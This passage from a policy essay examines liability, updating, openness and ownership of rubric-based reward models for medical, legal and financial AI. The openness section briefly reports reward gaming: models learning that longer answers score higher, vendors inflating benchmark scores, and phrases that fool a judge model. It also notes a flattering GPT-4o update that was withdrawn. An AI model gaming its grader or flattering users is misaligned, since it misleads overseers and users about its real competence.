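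California's milder approach, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* similarly distinguishes AI that supports care from the practice of medicine.

Unlicensed-practice claims are a poor way to correct a reward because they depend mostly on who gave the advice rather than whether it was right. A vendor facing the New York bill would do best to reward refusals and referrals to a lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", created a better incentive. The agency objected that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle.

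Licensed financial firms have the same duties whatever tools they use. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges over its automated adviser. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the firm hadn't told clients that it was keeping much of their money in cash even though its own analysis showed that this would lower their returns in most market conditions. An investigator could describe a reward model slanted in a firm's favor in a similar way.

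A general chatbot may escape these duties. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser because the advice was impersonal. A paid chatbot that advises a retired couple on their own savings looks much less like a newsletter, but it remains unclear whether it counts as an investment adviser.

### Should liability follow control?

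The AMA's framework relies on the principle, which many lawyers would accept, that people should answer for what they control. This gives each party a reason to fix the problems it can. But several parties had some control over the missing warning, so the principle isn't enough to decide how much each should pay.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested a more exact test in 1947. A party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If adding and testing an interaction criterion costs $20,000, and leaving it out creates a 10 percent chance of a $1 million injury, the omission is careless because $20,000 is less than the expected loss of $100,000.

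The effort a precaution takes depends on who takes it. A society would need to write 499,500 criteria to cover every pair among 1,000 common drugs. The vendor could check answers against an existing interaction database during training, and test the finished model on a few hundred invented patients who take warfarin. The doctor could check this one prescription with little effort, but thousands of doctors would each have to remember to do so. On this reasoning, the vendor should usually bear most of the loss and the doctor a smaller share. The society's share should grow if it held the final test and could have stopped the release.

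Non-profits that write rubrics reply that even a small share of the liability could make them stop. A society might earn little from a rubric that a vendor uses in millions of conversations, and one judgment like the pool institute's could ruin it. Groups representing association executives, pathologists and tissue banks submitted briefs in *Snyder*. Since 1997, federal law has protected individual volunteers at non-profits from most negligence claims, but not the organisations themselves.

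The threat is real, but the record doesn't show that liability ends standard-setting. The blood bank association went on writing standards and accrediting members after it lost. The New Jersey majority also gave good reasons for refusing the association special treatment. The association's members had a large financial stake in the rules, and it made its decisions without the public scrutiny or official oversight that a government agency faces.

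Justice Garibaldi's dissent offers a sensible compromise. She would have made the association liable only if it had failed to act in good faith, because its work was much like a regulator's. But good faith is a low standard, and a sincere committee can ignore evidence for years. The protection would be easier to justify if it covered only authors that publish their reasons, exclude people with a financial stake and respond promptly to warnings. The society that hadn't thought of interactions would then be protected, but not if it had received three reports of bleeding and done nothing.

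The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. A society that gave a reward model away would probably not be liable under the directive, but one that charged for a licence couldn't rely on this exemption.

### Indemnity, insurance and safe harbours

The simplest protection for a professional society is an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to pay the society's legal costs and any damages. A large vendor can afford this and gains the society's respected name in return. The patient can still sue both the society and the vendor. But the promise is worthless if the vendor goes bankrupt, and a vendor that carries the whole risk will want more say over the criteria, so the society could lose its independence.

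Insurance spreads the risk further. Doctors in the United States commonly carry $1 million of cover per claim, but vendors generally have no duty to insure. Requiring vendors to carry insurance, as the AMA wants, would help patients injured by a small company's product. Cover might be hard to arrange, because some insurers are pulling back from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. AI is hard to insure partly because one criterion missing from a reward model can injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while doctors' mistakes are mostly unrelated. A reward model shared by every vendor would make this worse.

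A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over tools that licensed professionals use with their clients, if the developers publish details of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. The vendor in the traced case could then avoid paying damages, while the doctor remained responsible for the prescription, which is almost the opposite of what the AMA wants. The Act would also reward developers for disclosure without requiring that the model work well.

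A safe harbour for following a guideline may not change much either. Maine tried one for doctors in a few specialties in the 1990s, and they hardly ever used it. A better condition for protecting a vendor would be passing an independent test that includes common drug interactions. The protection would end if the vendor learned of a failure and didn't correct it.

Some patients would still find that everyone responsible was immune, bankrupt or impossible to prove a case against. The United States compensates people injured by common vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A levy on clinical AI models could fund a similar programme. The vaccine programme works partly because it has a table of recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Nobody has a comparable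 table for bad advice, so the fund's administrators would often have to decide whether a patient was harmed by the model's answer or would have received the same prescription without it.

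## Keeping the reward current

A correct criterion can become harmful within a few years. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a 36-year-old man with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. He has raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The World Health Organization's 2015 guideline set the treatment threshold for such patients at 20,000 units. On 29 March 2024 the WHO lowered it to 2,000. A rubric that kept the old threshold would still reward a model for leaving him untreated.

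### From a new guideline to a new answer

Someone first has to notice the new guideline and revise the criteria. The developers then rebuild the reward by updating the reference answers, regenerating the criteria for individual questions and checking that the judge model applies them. They retrain the model, compare it with the old version on held-out questions, and release it. The table gives rough estimates of how long this would have taken, starting from 29 March 2024.

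| Author | Revise criteria | Rebuild reward | Retrain and test | Release | New answer reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 2 weeks | 1 week | 6 weeks | 1 week | June 2024 |
| Professional body, updating continuously | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | July 2024 |
| Consortium | 12 months | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | June 2025 |
| Regulator | 18 months | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | December 2025 |
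| Professional body, ordinary revision | 20 months | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | February 2026 |

Only two of these estimates rest on measured delays. The 4 weeks come from England's COVID-19 guidelines. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 29 days between the decision to update a recommendation and its publication. The 20 months are the time it took to revise a lymphoma guideline for German-speaking countries, from February 2024 to publication in October 2025, according to *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026). The consortium's 12 months are optimistic, given how long Europe's AI standards have taken.

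The vendor retrains the model no matter who writes the criteria, so the later steps differ little. Outside authors get a few extra weeks to test the result themselves. They lose most of their time before retraining begins.

A regulator could save many months by requiring vendors to follow the WHO's current guideline instead of copying the threshold into a rule. In the United States, however, a federal regulation that incorporates an outside publication normally covers only the edition the agency approved, so the agency would need a new rule to adopt a new edition.

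The choice of source can matter more than the speed of updating. European liver specialists had used the 2,000 threshold since at least 2017, so a rubric based on their guideline would have needed no change for this patient in 2024.

### How fast guidelines age

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) assessed 17 of the US agency's guidelines by surveying the experts who had written them and searching for newer evidence. Seven had become obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on heart failure and depression (AHRQ, 2002). Only three needed no change. The researchers estimated that a tenth of guidelines go out of date within 3.6 years and half within 5.8, and they advised checking each one every three years.

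Guideline bodies have often taken longer. *Updated recommendations* looked at nine updated guidelines from NICE, which writes national guidelines for England, and found a median of 7.2 years between versions.

A single bad recommendation can make a whole guideline outdated, so a rubric's author needs to know how fast individual recommendations age. In a 2014 study of 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, Spanish researchers estimated that 92 percent were still valid after one year, 81 percent after three and 78 percent after four. If clinical criteria aged at the same rate, a set of 10,000 would contain about 800 outdated ones after a year and 1,900 after three. Criteria about tone or asking for missing information should last much longer.

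New studies changed the direction of only one outdated recommendation. More often, they changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. But finding this out took 43 people nearly 1,200 hours.

Developers of living guidelines spread that work out by searching continuously for new evidence and updating one recommendation at a time. Australia's Stroke Foundation and Cochrane Australia produced the first electronic living guidelines, according to *Learning together for better health using an evidence-based Learning Health System framework*.

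NICE ran its COVID-19 guidelines this way, with weekly searches and a standing panel of experts. McFarlane and colleagues tracked 1,182 recommendations and found that the median one lasted 739 days. For drug recommendations the median was 335 days, and a quarter lasted 161 days or less. A vendor that rebuilt its reward once a year would have trained on a lot of superseded drug advice. COVID-19 was an unusually fast-moving subject, though, and these figures count small edits and withdrawals as well as changes in the evidence.

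Few societies could afford weekly searches on every topic without some automation. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of software for this work. Some of the results use an F-measure, which combines the share of relevant material that the software finds with the share of what it finds that is relevant.

| Task | Software | Result |
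|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant studies | Expanded search terms | Found 80% of them |
| Finding studies that answer a clinical question | Search by meaning | 88% of results relevant, but 60% of relevant studies missed |
| Extracting recommended actions from guidelines | Hand-written rules | F-measure of 82% |
| Spotting inconsistent evidence | Trained classifier | F-measure of 31% |
| Rating a guideline's quality | GPT-4o | Under 3 minutes instead of 90, but scores 12.5% higher than people's on average |

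The studies used different tests, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a more mature tool. None connected every stage in a working guideline programme.

Knauer and colleagues had two AI models with web search predict the lymphoma revision two months before it appeared. The models predicted 37 and 40 percent of its 30 substantive changes. One of them cited 12 studies that did not exist, and both tended to treat drugs approved in other countries as standard care in Germany. These were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. The same models were more useful for checking finished guidelines, where they found invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of cancer stages. A society could use a model to flag criteria that a new trial might affect, and leave the decision to its members.

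### Rulings and effective dates

In law, the right answer can change in a day. Until 28 June 2024, American courts generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That day the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. A bar association that owned a legal reward model would need someone with the authority to suspend an outdated criterion within hours, even if its replacement took months.

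A reward model should not simply favor the newest law, because a statute usually governs only events after it takes effect. A Chinese court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee signed in 2016 may have to apply the law from before the 2021 Civil Code. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on samples from about 52,000 judgments of this period. Every model scored above 70 percent when the new code governed the case and below 25 percent when the old law did.

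When shown a provision on its own, the models correctly identified whether it came from the old or the new law at least 88 percent of the time. A hint about the law's timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14 to about 50 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 still scored below 20 percent.

A legal rubric should therefore keep its old criteria and attach dates to them. Some date-dependent answers are easy to reward automatically. *LexKairos* (2026), another legal benchmark, tests whether a model can identify which version of a statute was in force on a given day, and a program can check the answer.

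Changes to financial rules usually come with more warning. In February 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission decided that most American share trades would settle in one business day instead of two, starting on 28 May 2024. A vendor had 15 months to prepare, but a model that gave the settlement time as one day before that date would have been wrong.

A rule may also not take effect on its announced date. In April 2024, the US Labor Department issued a rule that would have legally required more people who give retirement advice to put the client first. It was due to take effect in September, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it in July. A vendor that had already trained its reward model on the rule would have had to undo that work. A financial criterion needs a start date, and someone has to confirm that the rule behind it took effect.

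### Looking the answer up

Much of this change need not pass through the reward. Compare two criteria for the hepatitis patient:

- Recommends treatment only above 20,000 units.
- Finds the current WHO guideline, names the edition and applies its threshold to this patient.

The WHO's revision made the first criterion wrong but did not affect the second. A hospital could give the model the new document the same day, without retraining. The vendor would still have to give the document to the judge model before the next training run, or the judge might mark correct answers as wrong. The version-controlled guidelines that Mutisya and colleagues proposed would be useful for this.

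Siepmann and colleagues tested the idea within a week of the WHO's announcement. They gave GPT-4 five invented cases in which the old and new guidelines differed, and seven physicians judged the answers. The physicians judged 51 percent of the answers consistent with the new guideline when GPT-4 didn't have the document, and 91 percent when it did. The test was small, and the researchers had already found the right document for the model.

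Models can apply a change incompletely even when they are given the updated text. In a larger experiment, reported in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the text that updated it for each of 1,709 real revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 percent of the changes but fully applied only 77.9 percent. For example, it might identify that a treatment now suited more patients but leave out a condition on who should get it.

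Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a smaller model and found that 144 were incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. When told to put the new guidance first, the model gave outdated advice less often, but it applied revisions in full about as often as before.

Searching can add further errors. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One set raised its accuracy on questions about current guidelines from 79.7 to 85.3 percent, while the other lowered it to 76.6. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have conflicted with it. A library of approved documents would reduce this problem, and a professional society could maintain one without knowing how to train a model.

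Legal documents are harder to use because a ruling may not state its effect in one place. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each one overruled. The best two models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, named every overruled case for 73 and 71 percent of the opinions, respectively. When an opinion overruled two precedents, a model sometimes named only one.

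These failures are a reason to change what the reward trains models to do. Pairs of old and new recommendations like those Zeng and colleagues collected could become training questions, with credit only for answers that apply every changed condition. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Some knowledge also has to stay in the model, because it must treat a newborn's fever as urgent before it looks anything up.

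### Changes that nobody announced

The vendor's speed is also a risk, because a hospital that tested a model in January may be using a different one in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023, partly because the newer version was less willing to reason step by step when asked. Users had no warning of the drop. But vendors can also correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after releasing it.

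Version numbers are the simplest control. Several vendors let business customers choose a dated version that stays fixed until the vendor retires it, while ordinary chatbot users usually get whatever is current. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models* recommends frozen versions for future clinical studies and retesting whenever guidelines change. A frozen model's knowledge will become outdated, but a hospital can keep updating the documents the model consults.

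A version number shows only that the reward changed, while a change log would also record which criterion the author altered, what evidence prompted the change and which test results got worse. Retraining to correct the hepatitis threshold could make advice about fevers worse, so the tests have to cover subjects that nobody meant to change.

The FDA has a stronger control for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

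A plan for a clinical model might allow an update to a new edition of a named guideline if the updated model answers 300 unpublished emergency questions without a dangerous error. A model that made dangerous errors on 1 percent of such questions would have about a 5 percent chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresees and controls. If its device runs on another company's general model, that company could alter the reward without telling the manufacturer. The manufacturer would need a contract that guarantees notice and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one.

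### When the funder leaves

From 1998 to 2018, the US government ran the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free website that collected and summarised clinical guidelines. It had about 1,400 summaries in June 2018, according to AAFP's *AHRQ* (2018), a news report for family doctors. The government closed the site the next month, after the site's funding ended. Healthcare Dive reports that it had more than 200,000 visitors a month and an operating budget of only $1.2 million.

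ECRI, the non-profit that had run the site under contract for two decades, opened a replacement four months later. Its staff had to start over because they could not access the old records. The government agency had kept them but did not own the copyright in the guidelines and could not transfer it. A volunteer, Fred Trotter, had copied the guidelines before the shutdown and put them online, according to The Hospitalist.

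ECRI first planned to charge for the replacement but kept it free with a $2.4 million foundation grant, announced the next February (ECRI, 2019). In an undated notice on its website, ECRI says the service is temporarily unavailable while it reworks the platform, though it still accepts guidelines from their authors.

If a society lost the modest grant that paid for maintaining a reward, the lapse would be harder to notice than a website closing. The judge model would keep applying the old criteria, and models trained on them would sound as confident as before. The vendor would probably take over the updating, since it would have a copy and a product to sell, and the profession could lose the control it had fought for.

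A society could prepare for this by depositing a complete working copy, including the criteria, weights, sources and tests, with a second organisation that has permission to continue the work. Two or three years of running costs in reserve would give that organisation time to find funding. Each clinical criterion could also carry an expiry date. Deleting an expired criterion could remove the only check for a dangerous drug interaction, so a safer default would be to keep the warning and reward the model for checking the details against a current source until someone reviews the criterion.

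## Openness, secrecy and property rights

A society can leave a working copy of its reward model with a second organisation only if it owns every part of the model or has permission to share the parts it doesn't own. The owner decides how much of the model the public may see, and who is affected depends on which parts are published.

| Part | Who gains if it is public | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
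| Criteria | Clinicians and clients, who can object to them | The author, whose rivals get the work free |
| Points for each criterion | Anyone asking what the author puts first | An author with awkward priorities |
| Instructions to the judge model | Researchers who want to repeat the grading | Everyone, if people learn which phrases fool the judge |
| Parameters of a trained reward model | Testers looking for a slant | The company that paid to train it |
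| Training data | Researchers checking for overlap with the test | Patients whose records are in it, and publishers |
| Test results | Buyers comparing products | Vendors with poor scores |

### What readers can catch

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) prints all 29 of the general criteria its team used to train medical models. A doctor would probably question number 21, "The answer should provide a combination therapy," because two drugs are better than one for some conditions but worse for many others. An AI model chooses which criteria apply to each question, so this one may rarely do harm, but outsiders can ask about it only because the team published it.

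The researchers work at Optum, which belongs to the same corporate group as the insurer in the *Wit* case. A reader who suspects the company wants cheaper care can check the list of criteria and see that none mentions cost. Similarly, Mutisya and colleagues could criticise HealthBench's regional slant because OpenAI had released its criteria.

Clients have their own reasons to want disclosure. An investor using a bank's chatbot would want to know whether the reward gives points for recommending the bank's own funds. Many investors could read two pages of general criteria, though few would read a full list of 50,000.

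### What secrecy protects

A published test can leak into the text that models learn from. Suppose a model would answer 60 percent of unfamiliar questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68 percent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100), so a buyer will overestimate it. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test that keeps adding new medical cases, found that 38 models consistently did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. Leaks are a likely cause, though some newer cases may also depend on medical knowledge that the models weren't trained on.

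Secrecy also encourages vendors to fund the work. Physicians worked on HealthBench for 11 months, and a vendor has less reason to fund something similar for training if its rivals can copy the result immediately. OpenAI gave HealthBench away, but it gained a benchmark that carries its name and did not have to reveal its training criteria.

The third argument is that people will game criteria they can read. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the relevant Health-SCORE criteria in its instructions, with no extra training. Its HealthBench score for context awareness, which includes noticing missing information, rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while its accuracy score rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. Asking for missing information is good practice, so much of the gain in context awareness may be real. But a vendor that knows what a test rewards can raise its model's score without teaching the model much medicine.

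Hiding the reward would not stop a model being trained on it from gaming it, because the model can learn that long answers score higher without seeing the rubric. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to hide the final test, but a much weaker one for hiding the reward.

### A public test becomes a training target

Like Gunjal and colleagues, other researchers have trained on HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used a random 4,000 of its 5,000 conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) used 2,000 for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing.

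Splitting the conversations into training and test sets prevents a model from memorising the test. But the same group of physicians wrote both sets, and HealthBench reuses 34 criteria across thousands of conversations, so a model can be trained on criteria that also appear in the test. Showing that the model has become better at medicine, and not only at HealthBench, therefore requires a different test.

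The Health-SCORE team took a less direct approach, starting with the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's 477 conversations about health-data tasks, such as writing up a consultation as a medical note. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts refined the groups and reduced each to one general criterion. During training, a judge model gave an answer +1 for each relevant good quality and −1 for each fault. The reward was the average of these scores.

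The team then graded the trained models on conversations kept out of training, using the physicians' original criteria, and argued that this avoided circular evaluation. The separation was probably incomplete. Two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, which was 10 percent of the total, so there were about 5,000 assignments. The 477 conversations average 10.5 criteria each, which also comes to about 5,000. This suggests that the 29 general criteria came partly from the test conversations, although the paper doesn't say so. Three of the 29 include instructions for marking a criterion as met, so the team may have copied them almost unchanged.

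The overlap is less serious than training on the answers, because a rule against inventing clinical facts doesn't reveal what any particular answer should contain. The team also used CSEDB, a Chinese test with different criteria, and models trained with Health-SCORE did best there too. That is better evidence of a real improvement than their HealthBench scores. Their answers were about half as long as the original model's, so they hadn't gained points by writing more.

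*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring. Its method, MR-RML, starts with a grid of medical standards, scenarios and specialties. For each part of the grid, AI models write a question, grading criteria, and most of the good, middling and poor answers. A separate reward model learns to rank those answers on each standard, and its scores then train the medical model.

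The resulting model, Shanzhi-M1, scored 62.7 on HealthBench, ahead of 59.8 for OpenAI's o3. Jin and colleagues state that all their training data was distinct from HealthBench, but they describe no check for overlap and report no other test. A model trained on HealthBench could have added close variants of its questions to the training data without anyone intending it. The paper links to a public copy of the finished model, so outsiders could check by testing it on new questions.

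A developer could make test scores more believable by searching the training questions and criteria for near-copies of the test and publishing the search. It could also add a test written by people who had no part in the training.

### Whether the author should set the exam

A stricter remedy is to bar whoever writes a reward from setting the final test. Medicine and law already apply a similar rule to people. American medical schools teach students, but the National Board of Medical Examiners and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which are separate from the schools, run the licensing exam. They publish a list of topics and sample questions but keep the live questions secret. In 2024 they invalidated the scores of hundreds of people linked to Nepal because patterns in the results suggested that some had seen questions in advance.

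California's February 2025 bar exam shows why it matters to separate writing test questions from approving them. The State Bar admitted afterwards that ACS Ventures, the firm it paid to assess the exam's quality, had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. Law professors objected that the same firm had both written and approved the questions.

The main argument for having different organizations write the rubric and the test is that people tend to repeat their own oversights. A medical society that left drug interactions out of its rubric would probably leave them out of its test too, and the model would pass. An outside examiner might also forget them, but is less likely to have the same oversights.

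Separating authors from examiners has drawbacks, though. A small specialty may not have enough experts for two panels. Vendors will also train for whatever decides a product's release, so the examiners could end up deciding what the models learn. Medical schools have had this problem. Residency programmes used to rank applicants by their scores on the first part of the licensing exam, and students spent so much effort on it that the examiners made it pass-or-fail in 2022.

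The rule is compatible with the earlier argument that a society should keep a held-out test, because the society can use its test to check that the vendor followed its criteria while another body sets the test that decides release. If the release test is pass-or-fail and covers only dangerous errors, that body has little power over the rest of the reward. With those limits, the case for separation is stronger than the case against it, at least for products that can seriously hurt someone.

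### Who owns the raw material

Copyright protects the wording of a guideline but not its facts or recommendations. A paediatric society can stop a vendor from copying its text and charts into a set of reference answers, but probably not from paying a doctor to read the guideline and write new criteria that recommend the same care. Criteria written entirely by an AI model may have no copyright owner in the United States, where copyright requires a human author.

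Licences can restrict use further. The World Health Organization generally lets people reuse its guidelines free for non-commercial purposes, so a company would need permission to copy the hepatitis guideline into a commercial product. England's NICE requires a separate licence for AI uses.

American judges have disagreed about training on copyrighted work without permission. In February 2025 one ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a competing research tool. Four months later, another ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought.

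Many owners have chosen to sell access. In 2025 OpenEvidence signed agreements with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, and with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Microsoft agreed to pay Harvard Medical School for consumer health articles. Letting a chatbot look up and cite an article is different from letting a developer turn it into a reward, and a professional society's contract should cover each use separately. A society that licensed its guidelines for "AI use" in general could give away its reference answers, which are probably its best bargaining asset.

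### Royalties from a compulsory code

The AMA shows how much a profession can earn from a standard that others must use. It owns Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of five-digit codes for medical services that it first published in 1966. In 1983 it gave the government a free licence to use the codes in federal programmes. In exchange, the agency running Medicare agreed to adopt them and to use no competing system for doctors' services.

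Medicare began requiring the codes that year. Federal rules issued in 2000 extended the requirement to most electronic billing, and at least 45 states also require them, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in PatientRightsAdvocate.org's lawsuit against the AMA.

Each user pays little for the codes, but nearly everyone in American healthcare has to pay, directly or through a supplier. A medical practice pays $82.50 a year plus $18.50 for each user, so a practice with ten users pays $267.50. Health plans pay 24 cents per member, or $240,000 for a plan with a million members. The AMA's books and digital content brought in $296.4 million in 2025, of which $267.5 million remained after expenses. The AMA doesn't publish the codes' share of this, but the plaintiff believes it is most of it.

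The American Medical Association (2025) defended the arrangement in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy. An expert panel maintains the codes at no cost to the government, and specialty societies appoint 12 of its 21 members. Insurers and hospitals also have seats, and anyone may attend the meetings. The income gives the AMA a reason to keep the codes current, whereas the government's guideline website closed when its funding ended.

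Critics object to who benefits and who decides. Cassidy accused the AMA of abusing a government-endorsed monopoly. The government agencies on the panel can comment but not vote. In July 2026, Medicare's managers asked the public whether alternatives exist, citing concern about relying on an organisation with "such an obvious conflict of interest". *Kennedy asks the public to weigh in on the AMA's control* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that they had received more than 19,000 comments by the end of August. Yet the proposal that asked this question would also accept nearly all of the AMA's recommendations on the costs of running a practice. After four decades, the government would find it hard to manage without the AMA's work.

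In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the AMA had misused its copyright by making the government promise not to use a competing system, and the AMA later gave up that promise. But the court did not accept that the codes had lost their copyright by becoming compulsory. PatientRightsAdvocate.org now wants a court to rule that they have, so that it can put the 2026 edition online for free.

A society that licenses a reward could avoid some of this trouble by refusing exclusive deals, publishing its costs and limiting its fees to those costs plus a reserve. The American College of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology (ACAAI), itself a medical society, has asked for more transparency about the AMA's licensing and royalties, according to ACAAI's *The Senate HELP Committee seeks answers on CPT codes and coverage policies*. Medicare's managers, by comparison, write the codes for ambulances, equipment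 and supplies themselves, make them available for free and publish updates every quarter.

### When a private standard becomes law

American courts have increasingly let people share standards that governments have made binding. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, posted scanned technical standards online, and the standards body ASTM and two other organisations sued it in 2013. A trial judge eventually reviewed the standards one by one and ruled that posting those incorporated into law was fair use, a permitted kind of copying, while posting the others was infringement, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The appeals court in Washington agreed about the incorporated standards in September 2023. It added that the answer might have been different for a for-profit company, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case*.

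In April 2024, UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes, posted ten ASTM standards that the International Building Code refers to. Philadelphia had adopted that code. LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely* (2026) reports that a second appeals court refused to order the standards taken down, because the copying was probably fair use. The ruling was on a preliminary request, so it did not settle the case.

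ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and UpCodes showed the older editions that the building code used. Reed Smith explains in *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* that builders who want the latest guidance may therefore still buy it. It also warns that the ruling doesn't give AI companies general permission to train on copyrighted work. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court too readily accepted a lofty public purpose as a reason to allow copying.

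The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result through the law on access to documents. The European Commission had refused a request from Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, for four harmonised standards on toy safety. In March 2024 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the four standards. The ruling did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright, so people who can read a standard may still not be allowed to republish it or train on it. The same reasoning should apply to the AI standard EN 18286.

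If a government required vendors to train on a particular rubric, the rubric's author should expect people to obtain and share its criteria, points and scoring formula. The author could still charge for newer editions, but the public's free edition might then be out of date. With the hepatitis guideline, the free rubric could carry the old treatment threshold while paying customers had the new one. A safer law would require free access to every current edition and pay the author in some other way.

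The rulings concern documents that people can read, so it is much less clear whether they would cover the parameters of a trained reward model. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring vendors to meet the written criteria and letting them choose the reward model.

A regulator could require a model to pass a named examiner's test without writing the questions into law, as states do with doctors' licensing exams. The regulator could publish the topics and pass mark while the examiner kept the questions secret. Writing the questions into law would invite people to publish them, which would make the test useless.

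### Four ways to own a reward

Each form of ownership has a different way of paying for experts' time.

| Form | Who pays the experts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company asset | The vendor, from sales | The vendor can change or withdraw it at will |
| Licensed professional property | Vendors, through licence fees | Fees can rise far above the cost |
| Public domain | Taxpayers, grants or volunteers | Nobody has to keep paying |
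| Trust or foundation | Members' fees, a levy or an endowment | Large funders may gain influence |

The cost of maintaining a reward model can be modest. If 20 clinicians each spent one day a week keeping a specialty's criteria current, at $150 an hour for 50 weeks a year, their time would cost $1.2 million a year. A large vendor could easily afford this alone, and ten vendors sharing it would pay $120,000 each. The AMA's surplus from books and digital content is more than 200 times the $1.2 million, so a medical society could run a good reward model on far less than the AMA's income.

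Public-domain criteria would be the easiest to inspect and reuse, and a hospital in a poor country could adapt them without asking permission. But a vendor could remove the inconvenient ones and call the rest the society's rubric. The society could limit this by giving up copyright in the criteria but keeping the trademark on its name.

SNOMED CT, a large dictionary of clinical terms for electronic records, is a precedent for a reward foundation. The College of American Pathologists owned it until 2007, when it transferred the rights to an international non-profit. Member countries pay fees scaled to national wealth, and people in those countries can use the terms without paying for a licence. A reward foundation could similarly charge vendors according to their revenue and let researchers and small hospitals use its criteria for free.

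A foundation's charter has to be hard to change, because its assets may become valuable. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. After a 2025 restructuring, its foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares but kept the power to appoint the board. The founders of a reward trust could forbid any sale to a vendor and require the criteria to pass to another non-profit if the trust closed. They could also keep the examiner outside the trust, with its own income, so that the people who own the criteria never decide whether a model trained on those criteria is safe to release.
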